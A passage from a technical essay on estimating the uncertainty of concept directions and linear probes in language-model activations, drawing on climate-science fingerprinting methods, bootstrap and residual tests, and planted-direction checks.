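The angle between the estimate and the target hardly varies. If the noise is Gaussian and equal in all 4,096 dimensions, 95% of estimates from 500 texts per class lie between 17.2 and 17.9 degrees from the target. So we know quite precisely how far off the estimate is, but not in which of the thousands of perpendicular directions the error lies.

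Separate intervals for each coordinate would be misleading. With 50 texts per class and a concept that shifts every coordinate equally, about five in six of the 95% intervals would include zero. Yet the full estimated direction would still have a cosine of 0.71 with its target, which pure noise in 4,096 dimensions would almost never produce.

The formula is easy to use because it needs only the total variance, not the inverse of Σ. But we have to correct the length of D̂, because it includes the error. With 50 texts per class, its squared length averages 8. Subtracting the 4 that comes from the error recovers ‖Δμ‖² = 4.

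The formula is unreliable when a few directions contain most of the noise. For the eight product reviews it gives 18 degrees, but the typical angle is about 8, because most of their noise lies along the mean difference and changes its length rather than its direction. With massive activations, the angle can also vary a lot from sample to sample. We can avoid this by whitening first, which turns R into d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)/S, where S = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ. This is the same noise ratio that attenuated the scaling factors.

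The smaller of the two classes limits the accuracy of the direction. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study vectors that separate a small set of concept examples from N random examples. They prove that the variance falls as 1/N, whether the vector comes from logistic regression, a support vector machine or a mean difference. But they hold the concept examples fixed, since labeling is costly and a typical concept in one widely used image collection has only about 50. As N grows, the vector converges to a limit that still depends on those 50 examples. In the example above, increasing n₀ from 50 to infinity with n₁ = 50 reduces the angle only from 45 to 35 degrees.

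Wenkmann and Garreau also show that a score computed from the vector may not converge. The standard score is the share of inputs for which moving along the vector would raise the model's prediction. For inputs with no real sensitivity to the concept, the sign of the estimated effect can change with every new random sample, however large. Averaging the score over s independent samples reduces its variance in proportion to 1/s.

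### Comparing two halves of the data

We can also estimate the angle without computing any variances, by splitting the texts into two halves and computing a direction from each. Each half has twice the error variance of the full set, so R becomes 2R. The errors of the two halves are independent, so the cosine between the two directions is

r = 1/(1 + 2R)

With 50 texts per class, R = 1 and r = 1/3. The Spearman–Brown correction converts this to the full sample:

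2r/(1 + r) = 1/(1 + R)

Here it gives 1/2, the expected cosine between the full-sample direction and one from a fresh sample of the same size. The full-sample direction's cosine with the target is the square root of this, 0.71. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses the same two steps to find the highest correlation a perfect prediction of human survey results could reach.

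A similar ceiling applies when we compare two concepts. If the errors are independent, the expected cosine between two estimated directions is the true cosine multiplied by each estimate's cosine with its own target. With R = 1 for both, a true cosine of 0.8 would appear as 0.4. To account for this, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine between its false-negative and false-positive directions with the cosine between two half-sample estimates of the same direction. It splits the data by patient, so no person appears in both halves. However, the half-sample cosine understates the ceiling for full-sample directions (0.33 instead of 0.5 when R = 1), so it needs the Spearman–Brown correction first.

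Shared texts have the opposite effect. Suppose two concepts are unrelated, but a researcher computes both mean differences with the same 50 negative texts. Both directions then contain the same errors from those texts. In the example, this alone produces a cosine of 2/8 = 0.25.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing different concepts across halves. It covers 1,036 concepts in three models, with two halves of 500 stories for each pole of a concept, such as warmth and coldness. For every concept, the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times as far away as the estimated error in the direction, both measured as the sine of an angle. This is good evidence that sampling noise does not make neighboring concepts indistinguishable in that collection of stories.

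Agreement between the two halves isn't evidence that each vector represents its label. Both halves contain the same biases, such as longer positive reviews, so splitting the data can't reveal them. Likewise, the close agreement within each of Braun and colleagues' formats didn't show how much that format differed from the others.

### Texts from the same template

The formula for R assumes independent texts, but researchers often generate many texts from a few templates. Suppose each class has k templates with m texts each, and a share ρ of the total noise variance is common to all texts from the same template. The error variance of a class average is then

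ρ tr(Σ)/k + (1 − ρ) tr(Σ)/(km)

which equals tr(Σ) divided by an effective number of texts, km/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For ρ = 0.5:

| Templates per class | Texts per template | Effective texts per class | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 45° |
| 50 | 10 | 91 | 37° |
| 50 | 100 | 99 | 35° |
| 100 | 5 | 167 | 29° |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 17.5° |

Five hundred texts from 50 templates provide only as much information as 91 independent texts. Writing ten times as many texts from the same templates would reduce the angle by about one degree, while writing each of the 500 texts from its own template would halve the angle.

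Splitting the texts at random hides this problem. With 50 templates per class and ten texts per template, both halves contain every template and so share the same template errors. The directions estimated from the two halves have a cosine of 0.94, and the correction then gives an angle of 10 degrees when the true angle is 37. If we put 25 whole templates from each class in each half, the cosine falls to 0.48 and the correction gives the right answer.

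The same rule applies to the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data with replacement and repeating the calculation on each. To account for templates, we use a cluster bootstrap, drawing 50 times with replacement from the 50 templates and including all of a template's texts each time we draw it. Some templates may appear more than once and others not at all.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computes intervals by resampling in a study of 201 mathematical concepts. Many of the results concern pairs of structures, such as fields and rings, and pairs that share a structure depend on the same texts. Drawing the pairs one by one would therefore make the intervals too narrow, so Gangloff resamples structures and recomputes each statistic on all the pairs among those drawn. The intervals describe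 how the findings might change with another choice of structures, not the error in any single vector.

To put an interval on one of Gangloff's vectors, we would resample a different unit, the combination of subfield, difficulty and style. Each concept has up to 90 generated texts, two for each of 45 combinations. We could also split the combinations into two halves and compute a direction from each. If the two directions had a cosine of 0.70, for example, the full vector would be about 25 degrees from its target. But one model wrote all the texts, so resampling cannot show how the vectors would differ with another writer. For that reason Gangloff also built smaller collections from Wikipedia articles for 94 of the concepts.

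Bootstrap angles need a correction as well. A resampled direction is D̂ plus a new error, and D̂ is longer than Δμ because it already contains one error. The cosine between D̂ and a resampled direction is therefore

c = √[(1 + R)/(1 + 2R)]

With R = 1, the resampled directions lie 35 degrees from D̂, but D̂ lies 45 degrees from its target. Solving for R gives R = (1 − c²)/(2c² − 1), which we can use to compute the angle between D̂ and its target.

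The distortion is worse for a cosine between two concepts, because resampling shrinks it a second time. In the earlier example, where a true cosine of 0.8 was estimated as 0.4, the bootstrap values would center on 0.27. An interval covering the middle 95% of them could easily exclude both 0.4 and 0.8.

### Pairs and their agreement

Pairing can remove much of the template error. If each template produces both a positive and a negative text, anything it adds equally to both cancels in the difference between their activations. For n pairs, let δᵢ be the difference for pair i. Then

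R = tr(Cov(δ)) / (n‖Δμ‖²)

In the template example, pairing removes the half of the noise that comes from templates, so the variance of a single difference is 2 × 50 = 100. With 500 pairs, R = 0.05 and the angle is 12.6 degrees, compared with 37 degrees for the unpaired texts.

This assumes that the concept has the same effect in every template. If its effect varies between templates with a total variance of only 10, that variation averages out over 50 templates rather than 500 pairs. This adds another 0.05 to R and raises the angle back to 17.5 degrees. Researchers should therefore still resample whole templates, keeping the pairs intact.

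We can work out how many pairs we need from the cosine between a single δᵢ and Δμ. For one pair, the formula gives a cosine of 1/√(1 + T), where T = tr(Cov(δ))/‖Δμ‖². If a is the average of these single-pair cosines, then T = 1/a² − 1, and the cosine for n pairs is 1/√(1 + T/n).

| Average agreement of one pair with the direction, a | Angle with 250 pairs | Pairs needed for a cosine of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
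| 0.1 | 32° | 920 |
| 0.2 | 17° | 220 |
| 0.5 | 6° | 28 |

Braun's thesis measured this kind of convergence. For each of 36 behaviors, it compared vectors computed from 15 to 150 pairs to a reference vector computed from 500 pairs, with 25 random draws per size. Most behaviors reached a cosine above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The reference includes the pairs being tested, which somewhat inflates the agreement. By the formulas above, a cosine of 0.95 between a 150-pair vector and the reference corresponds to about 0.93 with the target.

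Braun and colleagues also found that behaviors whose individual differences pointed in similar directions had larger average steering effects and fewer questions on which steering shifted the model away from the intended answer. Overall, steering had this opposite effect on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviors. The thesis also reports that vectors for the more steerable behaviors converged faster. This isn't separate evidence, because it follows from the formula, in which high agreement among the individual differences means a small T.

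There are two possible reasons why low agreement predicts poor steering. The vector may be inaccurate, or it may be an accurate average of differences that point in many directions. More pairs would help only in the first case. Braun and colleagues favor the second explanation, that the model does not represent the behavior with one coherent direction. The high cosines between repeated estimates support this explanation, at least for the behaviors that converge quickly. For a behavior with an agreement of 0.1, 250 pairs would still leave an error of 32 degrees, so poor estimation could also contribute.

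High agreement can also be uninformative. In the thesis, formats with an instruction and no appended answer converged fastest, with cosines above 0.95 from ten pairs for most behaviors, but they didn't steer better than the other formats. Similar instructions precede every question, so the differences are probably similar partly because they all include the effect of being given such an instruction.

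### Why the probe is less certain

The closed-form probe, w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, contains the error in the mean difference and also the error in Σ, which inverting the covariance magnifies.

The simplest fair comparison assumes equal noise in every direction, so that the ideal probe is parallel to the true mean difference. With 5,000 texts, 4,096 dimensions and the values of tr(Σ) and ‖Δμ‖² used above, the estimated mean difference is 8 degrees from its target. As shown earlier, a probe without shrinkage achieves only about √(1 − c) of the best possible d′, where c is the ratio of dimensions to texts. With equal noise, this fraction is also the cosine of the angle between the probe and its target. Here the cosine is 0.43, which gives an angle of 65 degrees even if we know Δμ exactly. With Δμ known and ten times as many texts as dimensions, the angle would still be 18 degrees.

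Shrinkage reduces this error but changes which direction the probe estimates. A strongly shrunk probe is close to the mean difference and nearly as stable, but it may be far from Σ⁻¹Δμ. Resampling measures only how much the shrunk probe varies, not its distance from Σ⁻¹Δμ, so researchers should report the regularization weight, or the rule for choosing it, with the interval. If they tuned the weight on the data, they should repeat the tuning in each resample. Gao and colleagues found that the mean difference was more stable than even a tuned probe, which fits this account.

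When the noise is unequal, a probe's angle is easiest to interpret in whitened coordinates, the only coordinates in which its cosine equals the fraction of the best possible d′ that the probe achieves.

Using the same covariance estimate to calculate the uncertainty also makes the uncertainty look too small. The apparent standard deviation of the estimated amount of the concept in a text is only 1 − c times the real one. With 5,000 texts, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true amount for only 28% of new texts, compared with 92% if there were ten times as many texts as dimensions.

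### The same mistake in climate science

Climate scientists made a milder version of this mistake for years. According to Li and colleagues' paper on nonlinear shrinkage, DelSole and colleagues reported in 2019 that standard intervals for scaling factors are too narrow when scientists know the noise covariance only up to a constant factor. Another study that year found the same problem when scientists have to estimate the whole covariance matrix.

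Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in optimal fingerprinting is underestimated*, traced the low coverage to error in the estimated natural variability, which the usual calculations did not fully account for. They concluded that published ranges for human-caused warming and for climate sensitivity should be wider, especially where the signal is weak. They used simulated data with a known answer to work out how much to widen the intervals. On real temperature data, the wider intervals weakened the conclusions about detection and attribution.

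Later simulations by Li and Li showed that this repair was incomplete. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets with 275 dimensions and counted how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true scaling factor for human influence. The table gives their results for a weak signal and a noise covariance without a simple structure.

| Control runs | Linear shrinkage, widened interval | Nonlinear shrinkage, widened interval | Li and Li's variance formula and shrinkage |
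|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82.0% | 84.7% | 93.2% |
| 100 | 89.9% | 97.0% | 94.4% |
| 200 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| 400 | 96.7% | 94.0% | 94.8% |

With fifty control runs, a typical number in practice, the older methods' 95% intervals missed the true value three times as often as they should. The estimated scaling factors were nearly unbiased, but the intervals were too narrow. With linear shrinkage, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.19, so a 95% interval should have been about 0.74 wide, but the average width was 0.53. Applying Li and Li's variance formula to the same linear-shrinkage estimate raised coverage to 94.6%, so most of the improvement came from stating the uncertainty correctly rather than from a better estimate.

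Li and Li's formula also includes the noise in the fingerprint. For one fingerprint averaged over n simulations, and a weight matrix W, the variance of the scaling factor is

(1 + β²/n) [xᵀWΣWx + tr(WΣWΣ)/(n + β²)] / (xᵀWx)²

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary one, and the second comes from noise in the fingerprint. With 50 simulations, 1,000 dimensions, β = 1 and the ideal weights, the fingerprint's noise raises the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.33 to 0.60 when xᵀΣ⁻¹x = 9. For a strong signal, with xᵀΣ⁻¹x = 400, it rises only from 0.050 to 0.052.

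Researchers who score texts with a probe don't need this formula, because they can measure the spread of the scores on held-out labeled texts. The climate results are more relevant to intervals for the direction itself, because researchers can't learn the true direction from held-out texts. The widened intervals show that even a method designed to correct coverage can leave it well below the intended level, so a new interval for directions would need to be tested on planted directions before anyone relied on it.

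### An error budget

If several sources of error are independent and roughly perpendicular to each other and to Δμ, their contributions to R add, and the tangent of the total angle is the square root of the sum. The table adds the contributions for the 500 unpaired texts per class from 50 templates. It also includes the earlier example of one-sided label errors, in which annotators marked some long texts as positive and their errors turned the direction by 14 degrees.

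| Source | How to measure it | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Resample texts within templates | 0.05 |
| Templates | Resample whole templates | 0.50 |
| Labels | Carefully relabel a random sample and recompute the direction | 0.06 |
| Covariance | Re-estimate Σ and the regularization in every resample | None for the mean difference |
| Layer choice | Repeat the choice in every resample | None if fixed in advance |
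| Model seed | Repeat the analysis on separately trained models | None for a claim about one model |

The total is 0.61, or an angle of 38 degrees, and templates account for most of it. With 5,000 templates per class, each used once, the first two rows would fall to a combined 0.01, but the angle would still be 15 degrees because of label errors. These figures leave out a smaller effect. Label errors also shorten the mean difference, which makes the sampling error relatively larger.

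Layer choice doesn't fit into the sum, because vectors from different layers have different coordinates and the angle between them has no clear meaning. The choice can still be unstable. Gangloff looked for the layer that best separated mathematical concepts in 30 random halves of the texts. In a 64-layer model, the best layer was 24 for ten of the halves and 60 for the other twenty. Separation varied little over this range, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.78. A researcher could fix the layer in advance with almost no loss of separation, or report how often each layer was best and measure performance on texts not used to choose the layer.

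The random seed used to train a probe can matter too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each of their probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks 100 times with different seeds, and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Choosing the best seed instead of the median one lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average. Switching from a simple linear probe to the best probe design lowered it much more, from 0.064 to 0.025.

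Kramár and colleagues then resampled the seeds to estimate how often one design would beat another if researchers repeated the whole selection. Their chosen probe beat the linear ones in every resample, but beat a design found by automated search only 51% of the time. These frequencies compare the probes' performance rather than their directions. The resampling also kept the training and test texts fixed, so a result that holds for every seed could still change with a new set of attacks. Most of these probes are also nonlinear. A mean difference doesn't depend on a seed, and logistic regression with a squared-length penalty has a single best solution, so different seeds should give the same probe if training runs to completion.

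The language model's training seed also matters for claims that extend beyond that model. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so we can't directly average their vectors or compute the angle between them, but we can compare properties such as d′ or the similarity between pairs of concepts. For a claim about language models in general, we resample whole models. Gangloff's main comparisons use four models, one of which is the base model for another, so they provide fewer than four independent observations, no matter how many texts each model processes.

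## Testing the fitted model and the whole procedure

An interval for a direction relies on the assumptions that one direction describes the concept and that the remaining variation looks like the noise in the control texts. Climate scientists check such assumptions by examining the variation that the fit leaves unexplained. They also run the whole procedure on simulated data, where they know the correct answer. Researchers can do both with concept directions, and the second check takes them little compute.

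### The residual consistency test

Allen and Tett test the residual, y − β̂x, which is the part of the observations that the fitted fingerprint doesn't explain. If the noise covariance is right, whitening turns the residual into independent random numbers with variance 1. The sum of their squares is

r² = (y − β̂x)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − β̂x)

With Gaussian noise, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution. Its mean equals its degrees of freedom, which is d − m for d dimensions and m fingerprints, because the fit uses one dimension per fingerprint. A sum far above d − m means that the observations vary more than the control runs in at least some directions, or that the regression is wrong in some other way.

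In the two-region example, the residual is (−0.33, −0.67) and r² is 0.11. With one degree of freedom, a correct model gives a larger r² 74% of the time, so the fit passes. But the test is so weak here that the same residual would have passed even if we had assumed a noise variance 30 times smaller. With 1,000 degrees of freedom, however, the 5% limit is about 1,075, so the model would fail half the time if the real variance were only 7.5% larger than assumed.

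Allen and Tett used the test mainly to decide how many leading patterns of the control run to keep. Adding patterns nearly always narrows the interval for the scaling factor, even when the forcing has no effect, because the later patterns have unrealistically little variance in a short control run. Dividing by these underestimated variances also inflates r². They therefore accepted a detection only if it held when they kept few enough patterns for the residual to pass the test.

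They also point out that a single sum can hide errors that cancel. If the real noise variance is 1.5 times the assumed value in half of the dimensions and 0.5 times the assumed value in the others, r² still has the right average. Their remedy is to compute the sum separately for successive groups of patterns. Separate sums matter even more for activations than for climate data. If the variance of the largest direction is ten times what we assumed, r² rises by only 9 on average, while with 4,096 dimensions its standard deviation from chance alone is about 90.

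### Why two sets of control data

The filter gives the most weight to directions in which the control runs happen to vary little. A check on the same runs would show low variance in those directions even if their true variance were higher. Allen and Tett therefore compute the weights f from one set of control runs and estimate the variance of the scaling factor as fᵀS₂f, where S₂ is the sample covariance of a second set.

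In the earlier example with only two negative reviews, a probe along (1, −1) seemed free of noise. But on the other two negative reviews, (5, 3) and (3, 5), its scores have a standard deviation of 2, while the class averages are only 3 apart.

The residual test also uses S₂. Because S₂ is an estimate, the exact reference distribution is an F distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the chi-squared. Allen and Tett found that the choice between them made very little difference, and they preferred the chi-squared limit because it rejects more readily. The chi-squared limit works for a few patterns and a long control run. But with 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 texts in the second set, r² would average about 5.5 times its nominal value even if every assumption held.

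Similarly, for a concept direction, we split the control texts into two parts, keeping all texts from the same template together. We use one part to estimate Σ, choose the amount of shrinkage and compute the probe, and the other to measure the spread of the scores and test the residuals.

A split of this kind only guards against overfitting. Allen and Tett warn that two control runs can share a flaw even if they come from different climate models, because the models have many components in common. Two halves of a collection of product reviews also share a flaw if the probe will be used on customer messages. With the covariances from the earlier example, the squared length of a whitened deviation averages 2 for reviews and 5 for messages. Only a second set drawn from the messages would reveal this difference.

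### A version for many dimensions

When there are too few control runs to invert their covariance, researchers need a test that works with other weights. Li and Li developed one for their latent-factor model. For one fingerprint averaged over n simulations, with residual e and weight matrix W, their statistic is

Q = eᵀWe/d − (1 + s²β̂²/n) tr(WΣ)/d

where s² is the variance of a simulation relative to the observations. The second term is the average that the first should have if the model is right, including the noise in the fingerprint. The variance of Q is

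V = (2/d)(1 + s²β̂²/n)² tr(WΣWΣ)/d

and Q/√V approximately follows a standard normal distribution when d is large. Li and Li estimate both traces from the control runs, with corrections for the errors in the estimated noise patterns. If W = Σ⁻¹ and the fingerprint is exact, Q/√V becomes (r² − d)/√(2d), which is the usual normal approximation to the chi-squared test.

This test is a weak check on the overall size of the noise. Li and Li choose the variance multiplier so that the residual has its expected size, and by their formulas Q would be exactly zero if the test used the same fit and weights as that step. But they use different weights, and in the regional analysis they take the multiplier from a regression with three forcings and test a regression with two. The model can therefore still fail, as it did for the globe and three other large regions, but such a failure mostly reflects a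 problem with the shape of the noise or the regression itself. Interpretability researchers can avoid this limitation by estimating the size of the noise from the second set of control texts and keeping it fixed.

### The dispute over the method

The Gauss–Markov theorem gives conditions under which least squares is the most precise unbiased estimate that is linear in the observations. After whitening, the errors must be uncorrelated, have equal variance, and average zero whatever the values of the predictors. McKitrick objected in 2021 that Allen and Tett stated only the condition on the variances. Violating the zero-average condition biases the estimate, for example when the regression omits a cause whose pattern resembles a fingerprint.

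McKitrick also argued that the method can't meet even the condition on the variances. Keeping only the leading patterns leaves the rest of the noise unwhitened, and the whitening matrix is random because it comes from a finite control run. He wrote that Allen and Tett gave no formal null hypothesis for the residual test, no proof of its distribution and no study of its power, meaning how often it detects a wrong model. A noise matrix with variances slightly larger than the squared residuals would always pass, however biased the scaling factors were.

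Chen and colleagues supply some of what was missing. They state the null hypothesis, which is that the control runs and the noise in the observations have the same covariance, and derive the chi-squared distribution from it. They also show that the estimate is the best of those that use only the retained patterns. They agree that the power of the test still needs study.

Their claim that a wrong covariance causes no bias is easy to verify. For any weights f with fᵀx = 1, the error in β̂ is fᵀu. If the weights come from control runs that are independent of u, and u has mean zero, then the error also has mean zero, however poor the weights are.

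This answers the objections about whitening, but it assumes that u averages zero, which is the condition McKitrick accused Allen and Tett of omitting. Independent control runs can't guarantee this, because if the regression omits a real cause, that cause's effect becomes part of u. McKitrick seems right that a regression can pass the residual test despite such an omission. Chen and colleagues also seem right that estimating the covariance from control runs doesn't by itself invalidate the method.

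The independence condition is easy to meet if the texts we score share no templates or sources with the control texts. The covariance condition can hold if the control texts come from the intended use. The hardest condition to meet is that the errors average zero for each label. If positive reviews are also longer, for example, a regression on sentiment alone violates it. Randomly choosing texts and rewriting them to add the concept would satisfy this condition, apart from any side effects of the rewriting. For the mean difference, this condition matters most, because Σ cancels from the estimate and affects only its interval.

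The residual test helps little with an omitted concept, as the earlier example of anger and fear shows. The two directions have a whitened cosine of 0.9, and S is 9 for each. Suppose we fit only anger to texts that contain a fear of 1 and no anger, in a model with 4,096 dimensions, and that we know Σ and the anger direction exactly.

| Number of texts averaged | Estimated anger | Rise in r² | Rise in standard deviations of r² |
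|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 171 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1,710 | 19 |

The estimate is equally wrong in every row, but the test would reliably reject the model only in the last row. If we suspected that fear was a confound and looked at the residual only along the part of the fear direction that differs from anger, its average over four texts would typically be 2.6 standard deviations from zero. Hasselmann's argument for specifying a pattern in advance therefore applies to the residual too, and a list of likely confounds is more useful than a general test.

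### Testing whether one direction is enough

No published study seems to have used the residual test on concept directions, but it is simple to adapt. If one direction is enough, subtracting β̂Δμ from the activation of a text with the concept should leave something that looks like the activation of a control text. We can compute r² for many such texts and compare the values with those of held-out control texts treated the same way. With control texts as the reference instead of the chi-squared distribution, the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian.

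This version can miss the most thoroughly studied exception. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's finding that truth occupies two dimensions. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation, and the other depends on whether the statement is negated. Probes trained on affirmative statements ("Paris is in France") fail on negated ones ("Paris is not in France").

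Suppose that, in whitened coordinates, the average true statement differs from the average false one by (2, 2) among affirmative statements and by (2, −2) among negated ones. A probe trained on affirmative statements then has an AUROC of 0.98 on them and 0.50 on negated ones. If we pool the two kinds, the mean difference is (2, 0), and a probe along that direction has an AUROC of 0.92 on each kind.

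Subtracting the pooled direction leaves half of the true statements at +1 along the second coordinate and half at −1. The false statements split the same way, so their residuals look the same as those of the true statements, and the test passes even though it takes two directions to represent truth.

We have to compare the mean differences of the two kinds of statement instead. With n true and n false statements of each kind, the difference between the two mean differences has covariance 4Σ/n. If truth has the same effect on both kinds, the whitened squared length of this difference, divided by 4/n, averages d. In this example it averages d + 4n. With d = 4,096 and n = 100, the excess is 400, more than four standard deviations. Truth might also move negated statements in the same direction but less far, so a fair test should give each kind its own scaling factor.

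If we have to estimate Σ, we can get the reference distribution by shuffling. We subtract the average of each kind of statement, then repeatedly shuffle the labels "affirmative" and "negated", separately among the true and the false statements, and recompute the statistic after each shuffle.

### Evidence from truth directions

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* supports the view that one direction captures much of truth but not all of it. It compares a full linear probe with a single axis in fourteen models from six families. The gap between the probe and the axis widens with the share of facts that the model can't produce. A single direction could therefore pass a test on well-known facts and fail on obscure ones, so the test should cover both.

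*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates one direction for "is true" and another for "is false". If truth and falsehood were two ends of one axis, the cosine between these directions would be −1. On average over 16 models, the directions were less opposed than that. Estimation error could explain part of the gap. If each estimate had a cosine of 0.9 with its target and the errors were independent, an actual cosine of −1 would be estimated as −0.81. However, the directions were least opposed with the probe that performed and generalized better, so error is less likely to explain the whole gap.

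Other results suggest that some of the extra dimensions reflect the data rather than truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds linear truth directions for most tasks in Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. It also cautions that probes may learn features that are specific to a task or merely correlated with truth, and demonstrates this for negation. Harder statements in its data are also longer, so an apparent effect of difficulty could be due to length. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) summarizes earlier work as showing that the truth signal is robust for common simple facts but can shift with negation and may depend on the data set.

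*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) distinguishes the number of dimensions in which activations vary from the number needed to separate correct from incorrect answers. Activations can vary in hundreds of directions even when one direction is enough to separate the answers. Only the number needed for separation is relevant to whether a concept has a single direction.

The test can fail even when a concept has only one dimension, so after a failure we should first run it on held-out control texts. If those fail too, the estimate of Σ is wrong. If only the texts with the concept fail, we can check whether their residuals have a different average in some subgroup or just a larger spread. A larger spread with the same average could mean that angry texts, say, are more varied than calm ones. The mean difference is then still correct, but intervals based on control texts are too narrow.

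When the average differs between subgroups, the remedy depends on how the subgroups differ. If they differ in negation, a regression can include one direction for truth and another for the interaction between truth and negation. If they differ in the source of the texts, adding a direction for each source would describe the collection better, but we would learn no more about the concept. Reporting a separate concept direction for each source, with the angles between them, is more honest.

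### Planting a known direction

Climate scientists test a whole procedure with perfect-model studies, in which they treat a simulation with a known response as if it were the Earth. Li and colleagues used such a study to choose their forcings, and the best choice differed from the common choices in earlier studies.

For a language model, we can plant a known direction:

1. Divide a set of control texts at random into two classes and record their activations.
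2. Add a known vector v to every activation in one class.
3. Run the whole procedure, including the choice of shrinkage and layer, and compute an interval.
4. Repeat with new divisions and count how often the interval contains v.

With 1,000 repetitions, a procedure with a true coverage of 95% will usually have a measured coverage between 93.6% and 96.4%. With 100 repetitions, the range is about 91% to 99%, which is too wide to detect a moderate fault. The pool of texts also needs to be much larger than one data set, or the repetitions will mostly reuse the same errors.

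The division must match the design of the real study. In the earlier example, with 50 templates per class and ten texts per template, the true angle between the estimate and its target is 37 degrees. If we assign whole templates to the two classes, the planted test gives this angle. If we assign texts one at a time, most templates appear in both classes and much of their effect cancels, which reduces the angle to 17.5 degrees. A faulty interval that ignores templates would then appear to work.

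Planting the mean differences of other concepts as v, at realistic strengths, gives a fairer test than planting a random vector. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has almost none of its length along the few noisiest axes, whereas real mean differences may lie largely along them, as in the product reviews. We should also sometimes plant nothing, to see how often the procedure detects a concept that isn't there.

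*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies how narrow training on bad examples can make a model misbehave more broadly, used planted signals in a real model for a related purpose. One of its measurements estimates the exponent with which a loss grows along a direction. The exponent is 2 at an ordinary minimum and 4 at an unusually flat one. Planted directions with these exponents gave readings of 2.00 and 4.00, so the estimator could have detected a flat minimum. The researchers set the pass marks in advance. For another statistic, they planted an effect with the opposite sign in a simulation to confirm that the statistic could contradict their account. These tests show that the estimators can tell the alternatives apart, but they don't measure the coverage of an interval.

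### The limits of an additive plant

Planted directions have a serious weakness. We add the same vector to every activation, which leaves the noise unchanged, but a real concept might have a larger effect in some contexts than in others, or change how much the activations vary. A procedure can pass every planted test and still give poor intervals for such a concept.

*Improving Optimal Fingerprinting Methods Requires a Viewpoint beyond Statistical Science* (2024) examines the corresponding assumptions in climate science, namely that responses are linear and don't interact, and that variability has stable statistics. It recommends combining fingerprinting with the theory of how the Earth system behaves. A climate perfect-model test is less vulnerable to this problem than a planted direction, because the simulation that stands in for the Earth is itself nonlinear and its responses need not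 add up.

We can get closer to that situation by planting the concept in the text. We take a very large pool of texts, each in its original form and in a version rewritten to add the concept. We use the mean difference over the whole pool as the reference direction and test the procedure on small samples from the pool. The model now produces the shift, which can vary from text to text. In the earlier example with independent texts, a pool of 50,000 per class would put the reference within 2 degrees of its target, which is accurate enough to judge intervals based on 500. This test covers only sampling error. If the rewriting also makes the texts longer, the reference direction will include length, and intervals that cover this mixture of concept and length will still pass the test.

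Planting can also provide the missing evidence on the power of the residual test. We can add (2, 2) to one subgroup and (2, −2) to another, vary the strength of the second component, and record how often the model fails the test. We can then say what a pass means, for example that a second component at least half as strong as the first would have caused a failure 90% of the time.

### Random networks and shuffled labels

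In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple comparisons found that parts of its brain seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. It recommends comparing every result with results from deliberately uninformative alternatives.

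The comparison uses a Monte Carlo test. Let T be the result for the real model, such as a probe's accuracy, and run the same analysis on B randomized versions. If k of them do at least as well as the real model, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Twenty randomized versions are enough for a p-value below 0.05, if none of them matches the real model.

The researchers trained sentiment probes on 1,000 movie reviews, using BERT, a small language model from 2018, and 100 randomly initialized copies of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. In a test on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. With Pythia-160m, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For comparison, they randomized the model's layers but kept its trained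 token vectors. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random layers.

The probes may have detected sentiment despite these results, because words such as "awful" already carry much of the information and random layers preserve some of it. The random-network test matters for claims that the model has computed the concept. Someone who only wants to flag negative reviews can ignore the test, although a simple word count might do as well as the probe.

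*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations, using partly trained models, and shuffling the labels. Rotation can't test the accuracy of a linear direction, because if we rotate all the activations and refit, the mean difference rotates with them and every score stays the same. The same is true of a probe with ordinary linear shrinkage. In both cases, k would equal B and p would be 1. Rotation is useful only for testing claims that depend on particular coordinates, such as claims about single neurons.

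When we test with shuffled labels, as was done for the medical probes, we have to choose the layer again after each shuffle. If texts share templates and each template belongs to one class, we should shuffle the labels of whole templates.

Doing better than shuffled labels is a low standard, because an estimated direction can meet it and still be far from its target. In the earlier example with 50 independent texts per class, the squared length of the mean difference averages 8 with the real labels and about 4 with shuffled ones. If the noise is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the shuffled values vary by only about 0.1, so the real value would be larger every time, even though the estimated direction is 45 degrees from its target.

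## Using an estimated direction to steer

The checks so far test how close an estimated direction is to its target. For steering, the question is whether adding the vector to a model's activations changes the model's behavior. Weighting by the inverse covariance gives a better probe, but experiments suggest that it usually gives a worse steering vector.

### Comparing directions at the same side effect

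Sadeghi and Becker tested this with the linear-shrinkage family introduced earlier:

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ
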